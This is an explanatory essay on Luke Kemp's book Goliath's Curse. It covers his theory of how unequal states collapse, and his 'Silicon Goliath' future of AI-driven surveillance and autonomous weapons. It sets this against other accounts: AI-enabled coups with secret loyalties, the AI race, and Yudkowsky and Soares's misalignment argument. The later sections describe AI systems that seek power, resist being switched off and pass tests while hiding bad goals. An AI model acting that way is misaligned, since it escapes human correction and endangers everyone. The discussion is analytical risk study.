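# Luke Kemp's Goliath's Curse on artificial intelligence and the concentration of power

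## Kemp's theory of how states rise and collapse

Luke Kemp, an Australian researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, studies global catastrophic risk. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is a history of societal collapse from the ice age to the present, followed by a forecast. He argues that large, unequal societies tend to cause their own collapse, and that today's world system is one of them. The forecast includes AI, but the underlying theory is mostly about grain, bronze and kings, and draws on archaeology, psychology and evolutionary biology.

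### What a Goliath is

Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In these dominance hierarchies, the people at the top hold their rank because they can punish those below them, with violence if necessary. "Goliath" is a broader term than "state", which Kemp defines as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them. The Roman Goliath, for example, included the Roman Empire, which was a state, as well as the rule of masters over slaves, men over women and rich over poor.

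Kemp prefers to call societies such as Rome "Goliaths" rather than civilizations, after the biblical giant, a Bronze Age warrior who was huge, violent and easier to bring down than he looked. He objects to "civilization" partly because scholars have never agreed on what it means. The usual checklists include writing, which the Inca Empire lacked, and long-distance trade, which hunter-gatherers already practised some 200,000 years ago, when they moved obsidian more than 160 kilometres. He also finds the word too flattering. It comes from the Latin *civilitas*, which suggests restraint and good political conduct, and Kemp contrasts this with Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi where a single mound holds 272 burials, many of them ritual sacrifices.

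The substitute term, "Goliath," is not neutral, since it implies brutality and eventual defeat, but it does draw a real distinction. Archaeologists have found no sign of a ruling hierarchy in the cities of the Indus Valley, one of which had perhaps 40,000 people, so by Kemp's definition these cities had no Goliath.

### Goliath fuel

In an interview on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp rejected the familiar account of how the first states arose, in which farmers produced a surplus, somebody had to manage it, and the managers became rulers. He pointed out that roughly 3,000 years passed between the intensification of agriculture and the first states, and that some farming peoples never formed a state.

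His main example is Papua New Guinea, where people took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians but built no pyramids and had no pharaohs. They grew bananas, yams and taro. When the sweet potato arrived in the seventeenth century, the population boomed and people traded more elite goods, but still no state appeared. A simple shortage of food or people therefore does not seem to explain the lack of a state.

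Kemp's explanation is the crops. Grain ripens in a short, predictable season, on stalks that anyone can see, and wheat keeps for years or even decades. Bananas rot within days, and most tubers last six months at best. Farmers can also leave some tubers hidden in the ground long after the normal harvest date. A strongman on the Nile could therefore find the harvest, seize it and live off it for years, while his counterpart in New Guinea had nothing comparable to take. Kemp calls goods like wheat "lootable resources", a term he reserves for things that people can see, steal and store.

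Kemp argues that grain alone did not produce Goliaths, since many communities in the Carpathian Basin farmed and produced goods on a large scale for a long time without growing unequal. He adds two more conditions and calls all three "Goliath fuel". The first is monopolizable weapons, meaning weapons that a small group can keep to itself. Bronze axes and swords easily beat copper, wood and stone, and a few people could control the supply because the metals were scarce and the craft was difficult. Kemp says the first states in the Near East appeared only once people had such weapons. The second is caged land, territory that people cannot easily leave. Rulers have to bargain with subjects who can walk away. Egyptians lived along a river with desert around it, which left them without "exit options", as The Tyee (2025) put it in a review of the book.

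Egypt had all three fuels, so we cannot tell from the contrast with Papua New Guinea how much of the difference came from the crops. But the contrast is evidence against the idea that farming alone leads to kings. Kemp believes the same conditions hold today, and that the modern fuels include data, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### From inequality to collapse

The fuels gave people the opportunity to dominate others, and Kemp uses psychology to explain why they took it. He argues that everyone wants some status, which people can gain through prestige, by being useful or wise, or through domination, by using threats, force or control of what others need. For most of the past 300,000 years, foragers tolerated prestige and punished domination with mockery, expulsion and occasionally execution. In one of Kemp's examples, the men of a Ju/'hoansi group in southern Africa shot a hunter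 with poisoned arrows after he had killed three people. Foragers who were always on the move also had little to hoard, so a respected shaman or hunter could not turn a good reputation into a dynasty.

Storable wealth, better weapons and closed borders weakened those checks. The people who gained most were those keenest to dominate, who were disproportionately men and people who score high on what psychologists call the dark triad of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Kemp told Hagens that psychopaths make up about 1% of the population but between 3% and 25% of those in boardrooms and parliaments, though he conceded that the studies are murky. He also argues that power corrupts people who earn it by ability, citing experiments in which people placed in high positions showed less empathy and cheated more. People who feel threatened also tend to support a strongman, so one aggressive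 city-state could push its neighbours towards despotism.

The cycle then runs roughly as follows. Some families accumulate more wealth than others. Because one kind of power helps people gain another, these families use their wealth to hire soldiers, win office and shape what people hear, and inequality turns into oligarchy. The oligarchs keep competing with each other for status through monuments, feasts and wars, so they extract more and more from the same land and people, with diminishing returns. People who fail to join the elite become dangerous. In imperial China, for example, several rebellions had leaders who had failed the civil service examinations. Meanwhile, the rulers make worse decisions because they put keeping power first. The state then collapses after a drought, invasion or revolt that a healthier society might have survived.

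*Humanity’s Endgame*, Henry Wismayer's profile of Kemp in Noema magazine, describes an early case. Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey, arose about 9,000 years ago. For around a thousand years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes began to diverge, communal activity declined and skeletons showed more signs of heavy labour. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. The inhabitants had gone a few centuries later.

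Kemp argues that some people can fare better after a collapse. In Somalia, by his figures, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by almost 20% in the decade after the Barre dictatorship fell in 1991. People around the Mediterranean grew taller again after Rome's decline. Kemp grants that other collapses brought hunger, violence and mass displacement, and he expects a modern one to be much worse than past ones.

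### The evidence from state lifespans

Earlier books on collapse relied on a few cases. Kemp complains that Jared Diamond's *Collapse* covers only five, most of them small, isolated communities. In response, Kemp compiled a list of states with their start and end dates, which he named the Mortality of States dataset, or MOROS, after the Greek god of doom.

Published accounts give different sizes for Kemp's MOROS dataset. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021, and the publisher's description of *Goliath's Curse* uses the same figure. The main statistical study used only 324, all premodern. In the book, Kemp writes of "over 300 states" across 5,000 years, which combines roughly the smaller count with the longer period. He puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of the largest empires, those covering more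 than a million square kilometres, at 155.

The statistical study is *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer with Kemp and four other colleagues. They borrowed survival analysis from medicine, where researchers use it to measure how the risk of death changes with age. If states do not age, their risk of ending is the same every year, and a graph of their lifespans falls exponentially, with the shortest lives the most common. Scheffer's team compared this pattern with the 324 MOROS states, which span 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and with 291 polities from Seshat, a separate historical databank.

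Neither set fitted the ageless pattern well. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about the first 200 years and then stayed high without rising further. A person's risk of dying rises much more steeply with age, doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Because the risk for states levelled off, a few could last a thousand years or more, and reaching 200 years did not mean that a state was about to end.

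Kemp described further checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern held when the team left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. Where historians dispute dates, the team used both early and late estimates. Kemp also cited work on Neolithic farmers in Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before their societies collapsed. This fits his view of shocks as triggers. The archaeologist Timothy Kohler, a co-author of the study, told Washington State University that whether such events trigger collapse depends on a society's internal dynamics.

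The study does not test the part of the theory about inequality. MOROS records when states ended but contains little about why. It counts a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another as an ending, along with Rome's change from republic to empire and cases in which government, writing and cities all disappeared. Kemp acknowledges this and says that real collapses still need to be separated from changes of elite. In the BBC article, he lists inequality as one of several possible causes of ageing, along with environmental damage and disease in crowded cities. The case for inequality in particular rests on archaeological sequences like the one at Çatalhöyük, which are suggestive but come from places that failed. To know how dangerous inequality is, one would also need to know how many very unequal societies survived for centuries.

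### Objections

The ageing result itself is open to doubt. The physicist Tobias Wand, in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024), asked whether short-lived states might simply be missing from the records. A state that fell after ten years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, or historians may have filed it under "uprising". Wand assumed that the true risk of ending is constant, so that lifespans of length *t* occur in proportion to exp(−λₛ*t*), where λₛ is the risk per year. He then assumed that the chance of a state entering the dataset grows with its age, as 1 − exp(−λₚ*t*), where λₚ sets how quickly a state becomes visible to historians. Multiplying the two gives

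exp(−λₛ*t*) − exp(−(λₚ + λₛ)*t*),

a curve that starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then declines. That is close to the shape of the real data, and no state in the model ages at all.

On MOROS, Wand's model did almost as well as the ageing model. The gap was about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, and statisticians treat that as negligible. On Seshat the ageing model's lead was slightly larger. Wand did not set out to refute Scheffer's team, who had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states. But because two such different models fit the data about equally well, we cannot tell from the data which is true. Other studies have found a constant risk. Samuel Arbesman found it in 42 empires, and Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found it in lifespans that Kemp had collected. The larger samples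 in the 2023 study are a reason to take ageing seriously, but it is still only a hypothesis with some support.

Another dispute is over whether life before Goliaths was as peaceful and egalitarian as Kemp claims. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that violence caused 15% of deaths in the Palaeolithic, which would make early states look more like a remedy than a curse. Kemp prefers an estimate of 1.3%. He relies on surveys of ancient skeletons and on the anthropologist Brian Ferguson, who checked Pinker's list of 21 sites and found duplicates, sites with a single violent death, and only one usable case from the Stone Age. Kemp seems to have the stronger case, but many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and he accepts that small-scale war may have existed without leaving evidence.

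*Goliath's Curse* (2026), a review in Peace Magazine, calls the book an "all-encompassing grand narrative" about millennia in which almost everyone who lived is absent from the record. Kemp makes much the same complaint about history in general, which he says gives a "1 per cent view" because the rich left the palaces and inscriptions. He therefore studies bones, teeth and house sizes instead of rulers' claims about themselves. Some scholars also doubt that the word "state" can cover societies as different as ancient Egypt and the modern United States. Kemp replies that they are attacking Max Weber's definition, a monopoly on violence, and that his own broader definition covers both.

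Wismayer put it to Kemp that the modern system has made ordinary people better off. Kemp agreed that vaccines, mass literacy and low infant mortality are real achievements, but he credited most redistribution to unions, public health campaigns and other movements against domination. He also said that rich countries' prosperity still depends on exploiting poorer ones.

### From premodern states to three futures

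None of this evidence bears directly on AI. Scheffer's team left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and partly because, as Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reported, modern states behave in fundamentally different ways. No ruler in the sample had machine learning or could have destroyed the whole world by mistake. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies should not expect to be immune to the old mechanisms. Kemp goes further and sees the modern world as a more intense version of the ancient one, with more energy use, denser cities, more hierarchy and the same human psychology. This is an argument from analogy, and Kemp says in the BBC article that it is unclear whether today's world system follows the pattern of the premodern states.

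Kemp calls that system the Global Goliath and sees three possible futures for it. He thinks the most likely is self-termination, a worldwide collapse that the system brings on itself. The second, which Wismayer describes as plausible, is a "Silicon Goliath" in which rulers use algorithms to crush democracy and freedom. The third is deep democratic reform, including citizens' juries. Kemp considers reform the only viable way out but less likely than collapse.

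## The Silicon Goliath: rule through data, surveillance and autonomous weapons

The Silicon Goliath is the one of Kemp's three futures that depends most on AI. It is a lasting hierarchy whose rulers gather data on everyone, use AI to understand and steer them, and hold weapons that only a few people need to control. The machines work as their owners intend. The show notes to *From Rome to Right Now*, El Podcast's interview with Kemp, list as a main point that AI "need not be Skynet to be dangerous", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

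### From data to enforcement

The parts of this scenario appear in the book. According to Wismayer, Kemp argues in the last part, "Endgame", that today's lootable resources include data, fossil fuels and synthetic fertilizers, and that today's monopolizable weapons include autonomous drones and nuclear warheads. He thinks the land is more caged than ever because of national borders and a "stalker complex" of mass surveillance. In the introduction, Kemp also lists control of information as a form of power and says a bureaucracy, a priesthood or a big tech company can hold it. The sequence below, which connects these parts, comes from his interview on The Great Simplification.

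The Silicon Goliath starts with the extraction of data. Companies and states collect the records people leave when they search, shop and pay tax, much as the pharaohs collected grain.

AI then turns the records into knowledge of each person. Kemp said that Narmer, the first king of Egypt, would have known very little about his subjects. The head of Google or of a modern state can find out a person's name, income bracket and searches, and use them to infer the person's sexual tastes and politics. Companies use this knowledge to influence what people buy, and intelligence agencies use it to identify dissidents as well as threats. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes tools such as face-recognition networks that cover whole cities, software that removes social media posts in real time, and dashboards that predict crimes. These systems take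 in huge amounts of data and act on it with no human in the loop, whereas earlier rulers needed people to read their informers' reports.

Surveillance also does the job of caged land. Where early states had rivers and walls, Kemp said, the Silicon Goliath has mass surveillance.

The last step is force, and Kemp expects "killer robots" to serve rulers as bronze swords once did, because one person or a small group could control them. He sees a precedent in nuclear weapons, which the US president alone can decide to use. But nuclear weapons don't help a government collect taxes or clear a street. Autonomous weapons are far more useful for governing because they could threaten a single household.

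*The People's History of Collapse* (Jehn, 2025) uses an imaginary fishing village to show how the fuels work together. One family finds a good spot and smokes its surplus fish to preserve them. It feeds its neighbours in bad times, so they come to owe it favours, and it then arms some of them to guard the store. Anyone who objects cannot win a fight, and cannot easily leave because they depend on the same fishing grounds. The fuels also work together in the digital version. A company that has data but no force can sell advertising but cannot force anyone to obey, and an army needs data to know whom to arrest.

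### Why Kemp expects it even if catastrophe is avoided

Kemp asked Hagens to suppose that people decarbonize the economy, align the more dangerous AI systems, keep nuclear weapons in check and get very lucky. Even if all this happened and living standards rose, he would still expect a Silicon Goliath, because none of these fixes changes who holds power. Alignment could make this problem worse, because an AI system that reliably followed orders would be more useful to a dictator.

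As evidence that power is becoming more concentrated, Kemp said that 5.7 billion people live in autocracies, and that about 45 countries are becoming more autocratic while only 18 are becoming more democratic. He added that wealth inequality has grown since the 1980s. These figures support his claim, but they do not measure how much AI has contributed.

Kemp forecasts both mass surveillance and collapse, and the two are compatible because the world could enter a Silicon Goliath first and collapse later. He told Hagens that "mass surveillance states are close to the default condition", and he told The Guardian that "self-termination is most likely" (quoted in Tangermann's *Rude Awakening*). Rulers already have many of the tools of surveillance and gain from using them now. A global catastrophe may be unlikely in any one year, but the risk adds up for as long as states and companies keep racing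 each other. If the risk were 0.5% a year, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5% over a decade and 63% over two centuries.

It is less clear how long a Silicon Goliath would last. Kemp's theory implies that it would be fragile, because oligarchs make bad decisions and keep extracting more. But he also said that the earliest states were fragile partly because their rulers had few means of control, often not even writing for propaganda. According to Jehn's summary of the book, rebellions brought down fewer of the later, more powerful empires, which fell more often to outside shocks. The Han dynasty in China was an exception. By Kemp's account, a small popular uprising grew until rebels captured the capital, and the dynasty ended within five years. Good surveillance might have stopped that uprising early, but it would not have helped against a drought.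 A Silicon Goliath might therefore be hard to overthrow but still easily destroyed by an outside shock.

### Is data lootable in the way grain is?

Grain counts as lootable because it is easy to see, steal and store. Data is visible only because people now do so much through devices that keep records, and a conversation in a field still leaves nothing to collect. Data is cheap to store, but much of it goes out of date. Last year's address may be worthless, although fingerprints stay useful for life.

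The comparison between data and grain is weakest on theft. When the king's men take a farmer's grain, he has less to eat, but when a company copies someone's search history, that person still has it. They lose privacy, and some bargaining power against anyone who knows their weaknesses. Copying also makes data harder to monopolize than grain, because two governments can use the same stolen database. Rulers can't feed soldiers with data either. They have to turn it into money, through advertising for example, or into predictions about people, and that takes chips, electricity and engineers.

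So data is lootable only in a loose sense. It fits better under what Kemp calls control of information, since rulers would use it mainly to understand and manipulate people. The closest modern equivalent of a granary may be the data centre, because it is large, visible and expensive, and its owner can shut others out.

### Does surveillance cage people?

Surveillance takes away people's chance to hide, organize in private or stop paying tax unnoticed. It does not physically stop them from leaving, as a desert does, so someone under constant watch can still board a plane if the border is open.

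Kemp uses the idea of caging broadly, however. He told Hagens that as farming populations grew and land became scarce, people found it harder to move, even where no river or desert blocked the way. Surveillance can also make an existing barrier much more effective. Kemp writes that the Great Wall of China was meant partly to keep citizens in. Unlike a wall, a border guard with face recognition can stop one dissident and let everyone else through.

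Surveillance can follow people abroad, too. Kemp gave the example of Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that can break into a phone using only its number, without the owner clicking on anything. He said that NSO had sold it, with Israeli approval, to hostile states such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Police may therefore be able to read the phone of someone who has fled their country. The sales also suggest that these tools will not stay with a single ruler. Kemp compared the trade to a racket, in which elites who are supposed to be enemies help each other gain power.

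Older regimes tried to control movement and speech without such tools. Under Barre, the Somali government restricted foreign travel and could punish even gossip with death, yet armed rebels overthrew it. A government that could read most private messages would have a better chance of finding rebels before they could overthrow it.

The modern cage also differs from the ancient one in how much rulers need their subjects. The threat to walk away made early rulers bargain, but it works only if rulers want people to stay. A pharaoh needed farmers to supply his grain and his army, whereas a ruler with machines to do the farming and fighting might be happy to see the discontented go.

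### Rulers who no longer need people

Several other accounts of AI and power begin with this loss of dependence. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens' education and welfare because its income does not depend on their work, a problem economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace workers would give states and companies a similar reason to stop investing in people. Drago also discusses the subject in *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

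The research organization Forethought has focused on how someone might seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work instead. They worry that leaders might deploy AI systems loyal only to them, that developers might build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and that a small group might keep the most powerful capabilities, such as those for cyberattacks, to itself. The careers organization 80,000 Hours gives similar reasons for treating extreme power concentration as a major problem.

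The rulers Kemp describes, by contrast, extract things from people, so they must still need what people have. He calls population the "great amplifier" of power, because a ruler can do more with more subjects, or with healthier and more skilled ones. Drago and Laine describe a world in which that is no longer true. Both accounts could be right at different times. Kemp's fits a period in which companies want people's data, attention and labour. If AI later replaces most workers, the greater danger may be that rulers neglect people.

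The other accounts also depend more on future technology. Kemp's scenario requires better versions of existing tools, while a ruler who wanted to do without workers and soldiers would need AI and robots that could reliably replace nearly all of them. The oil comparison doesn't make the outcome inevitable either, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one.

### An order to fire on a crowd

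Suppose a ruler wants to disperse a large, unarmed crowd outside parliament by shooting at it. The order passes from a general to several officers and then to 500 soldiers. Any of them can refuse, stall, warn the crowd or fire over people's heads. Some may have relatives in the crowd. The soldiers also watch each other, and while the first to lower a rifle risks severe punishment, the fiftieth risks less because the ruler cannot easily punish all fifty. A ruler who fears a mutiny may never give the order.

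This protection often fails. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him.

Now suppose the ruler has 500 armed drones, with five people in a control room. The drones run the same software, so if it allows the order, they can all fire. The ruler therefore has to worry mainly about the five operators, and it is much easier to find five loyal people than 500. If each operator has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five obey is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 500 soldiers and the same odds, the chance that all obey is practically zero, and the ruler should expect about 50 refusals. These numbers are only an illustration, because real soldiers influence each other and a massacre does not require all 500 to shoot.

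Other people can still obstruct the ruler. Engineers have to build and maintain the drones, and a developer could program them never to fire on civilians. But these people would have to act long before the crowd gathered, perhaps without knowing how the ruler would use the drones, and the ruler would have time to replace anyone who resisted.

It is also uncertain whether a small group could keep such weapons to itself. Kemp told Hagens that throwing spears probably helped early humans stay equal, since two men could kill a would-be tyrant in the night. Cheap drones could have a similar effect because rebels can get them too. Large drone fleets with secure communications are more like bronze swords, because few groups have the factories, chips and expertise to produce such fleets.

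### Anthropic's refusal and the Maven system

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its AI model, Claude, for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February, according to the Dispatches essay *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a national security threat to the supply chain. They banned it from government contracts, along with any business that used its products.

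The two uses that Anthropic ruled out are central to Kemp's scenario, and the government punished the company for refusing them. This is evidence that even an elected government may resist such limits, but it does not show that the government had used Claude for either purpose.

The refusal was only a partial check. Dispatches reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly offered themselves as alternatives, and xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. The essay still predicts that the administration will have to back down, because Claude is so deeply embedded in the systems of the government and its suppliers. Jehn notes that very few companies could build general AI or mass surveillance. This gives each company some power to refuse, but it also means a government needs to win over only one or two.

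The US and Israel went to war with Iran the day after the ban. US forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the school strike. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military says that humans make the final targeting decisions. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

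If the military's account is right, Maven was therefore not an autonomous weapon of the kind Kemp describes. The US was also using it in a foreign war rather than to control its own citizens. Someone could still have refused to approve a strike, but people who approve targets at this speed may have little time to question them, although we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school. If outdated intelligence was to blame, the strike also shows the danger of relying on old data. A government that used old records to find dissidents would make similar mistakes, and if its weapons were fully autonomous, there might be nobody to stop the strikes.

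## The race to build advanced AI, and the comparison with misalignment

A Silicon Goliath needs AI that works, whereas in self-termination, the future Kemp considers most likely, AI is one of several technologies that could go catastrophically wrong. Parr (2025), in *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, quotes him listing it alongside some 10,000 nuclear weapons, killer robots, engineered pandemics and climate change. He says a modern collapse would be much worse than the ancient ones because most people now depend on global infrastructure and could not simply go back to farming, and because rulers fighting to keep their position have nuclear weapons instead of swords.

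Kemp's argument is more about why anyone would build AI that might cause a disaster than about how the disaster would unfold. He told Hagens that a researcher in his field in the 1950s would have worried only about nuclear weapons, whereas his colleagues now also study AI and engineered pandemics. He expects the list of threats to grow as long as the races that produce them continue.

### Goliath traps

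A Goliath trap is a race for resources, arms or status in which each competitor follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The textbook case is a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding another cow, so they all add cows until the grass is gone.

An AI race can have the same structure. Say two companies each want to build a very powerful system first, and each can work carefully or rush. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 6%. If both rush, the odds are even again and the risk is 10%. (I.e. the danger grows with the haste; the figures are invented.)

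Suppose a company cares only about winning a race that doesn't end in disaster. If its rival is careful, the company has a 49% chance of that by being careful too, and about 85% by rushing. If its rival rushes, it has about a 9% chance by being careful and 45% by rushing. Rushing gives the better odds in both cases, so both companies rush, and each has a 45% chance instead of the 49% it would have had if both were careful. The risk of disaster for everyone else rises from 2% to 10%.

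Many writers call this a multipolar trap, or "Moloch", after a god associated with child sacrifice. On The Great Simplification, Kemp objected to both names. He said "Moloch" makes the problem sound ethereal and too hard to overcome, and "multipolar trap" suggests that anyone in that position would fall in, whereas he thinks most people wouldn't. Players of a pasture game tend not to ruin the pasture when experimenters let them talk to each other, and the economist Elinor Ostrom documented real communities that managed shared resources sustainably. Kemp thinks the people most likely to fall in are those high in the dark triad and those trained in finance or economics, who have learned to expect others to cheat.

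The invented race shows why the players matter. If a win scores 1 and a disaster −10, being careful now scores 0.29 against a careful rival, and rushing scores 0.25. Against a rival who rushes, the scores are −0.51 and −0.55. Being careful is the better choice either way, so the players are no longer trapped into rushing.

Kemp believes ordinary people are more like these cautious players, while states and corporations are more like the reckless ones. He asked Hagens to imagine ExxonMobil or the United States as a person who boasts constantly, gives away less than 1% of their wealth, stockpiles weapons and suspects the neighbours.

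The experiments show that such traps are not inevitable, but they mostly involve small groups playing for small stakes. Hagens objected that methods which work for a hundred people may fail for eight billion. Group size is probably not the main obstacle for AI, because only a few companies are near the front. They can easily talk to each other, but they can't easily check what a rival is training in private.

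### Companies that warn and build

Kemp calls the groups behind most catastrophic risk "agents of doom". In an article for the BBC, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power". He argues against the idea that humanity as a whole is endangering itself. Very few people, for example, have any say in whether a company trains a more powerful AI system.

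OpenAI is one of his main examples. Kemp told Hagens that the company says AI could cause human extinction, and that Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, puts the likelihood at 25%, yet both companies keep building it. He also said surveys show that most people do not want anyone to try to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

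The companies' usual defence is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it should be somebody careful. If they sincerely believe this, it is a problem for part of Kemp's theory, because decent people could also be drawn into the race just by expecting the worst of their rivals. Replacing a few psychopaths in the boardroom would then not end the race.

Kemp has a good reply, however. As Wismayer summarizes the book, the architects of AI muse about extinction while lobbying governments to obstruct regulation. A company that is racing only because its rivals are should welcome a rule that slows everyone down equally. A company that fights such a rule probably wants what winning would bring. This isn't conclusive, since a national law would not bind foreign rivals and a company may have honest objections to a particular bill. But Kemp also points out that competitors cooperate when it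 suits them, as he says the chemical companies 3M and DuPont did to suppress information about the dangers of their products.

### The quarrel with existential-risk research

The phrase "agents of doom" already appears in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), an essay Kemp wrote with Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or its prospects will be permanently ruined. This approach combines total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the total amount of wellbeing, partly by bringing more happy beings into existence), transhumanism (the view that it is valuable to go beyond human biology), and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future often matter most). They point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's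 early definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died in a nuclear war.

Someone who believes that nearly all value lies in a high-tech future has a reason to keep building AI. Cremer and Kemp's example is *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. They say Ord recommends research into aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They note that the field of existential risk studies is much more willing to restrict dangerous biological research, and suspect this is because such research, unlike AI, has no place in the techno-utopian vision.

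They also dispute the assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology. During the Vietnam War, the US tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. The case is evidence against determinism, but it is a little awkward for Kemp's later claim about states, because rival governments got out of an arms race. AI is also harder to give up, since it is profitable as well as militarily useful.

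Some of the criticism is out of date. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and several leading believers in misalignment now want a much broader halt. They also don't need total utilitarianism to make their case, because the death of everyone alive is terrible on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction.

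The complaint that researchers neglect politics is better supported. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of big technology companies. But they ran their search in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place.

### The misalignment argument

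Cremer and Kemp called the story of extinction from AI "far from complete". The best-known attempt to complete it is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Their argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well in training, rather than writing its goals in code, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation.

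Those goals may differ from what the engineers wanted. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares discusses the book's comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. It produced people who enjoy sugar and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A system trained to be helpful might likewise acquire a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training, and the difference might not become apparent until the system had new options.

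Most goals are easier to achieve with more power. Money and advanced technology help with a wide range of aims, and having more of them usually helps more. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales explains why many goal-driven systems might therefore seek a great deal of both. They would also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose to a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task. They compare this to a beginner playing a chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. A superintelligence would take the land and energy that people need and use them for something else, even if it didn't hate anyone. Because the fault lies in the training method, the outcome would be the same whether a company, a dictator or an elected government built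 the system, which is why the title includes the word "anyone".

One objection to the comparison with evolution is that natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can test a system, find faults and retrain it. That is an advantage, but a system with bad goals might behave well while people could still correct it, and its test results would then look the same as those of a system with good goals.

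Bales mentions other ways the argument could fail. Developers might have enough control, even if imperfect, to ensure some minimal respect for people, and language models may make it easier to give a system desirable goals. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and finds that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. Experts are divided too. Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously. The argument is a good reason to treat loss of control as a serious risk, but it falls well short of supporting the near-certainty in the book's title.

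### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger somewhere between Kemp's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Like Drago and Laine, they start from the idea that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. The need for people could disappear even if every AI system did exactly what its owner specified.

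But Kulveit and colleagues think the people at the top could lose control as well. A company whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. A politician may ask an AI system which law to pass, then how to write it, and then what the existing law says. Elections would continue, but after a while neither the voters nor the politician would really control what the government does.

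Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will not starve, but they will rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them.

Kemp would call the competition in this story a Goliath trap. But he expects an elite to end up with the power, while Kulveit and colleagues think it possible that no human will have much. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity could permanently lose control, and perhaps die out, but their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that plots against people.

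An owner with obedient AI could order it to warn him whenever he was losing control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push him to let it happen anyway, since anyone who slows down to keep people in charge loses to someone who doesn't. This seems right while there are rivals. But a ruler who had beaten all of them could slow down without losing, and the result would then be a Silicon Goliath after all.

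Such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as another weak point. Under Kemp's theory, this is a large assumption. A nuclear war could destroy chip factories long before AI replaces most workers.

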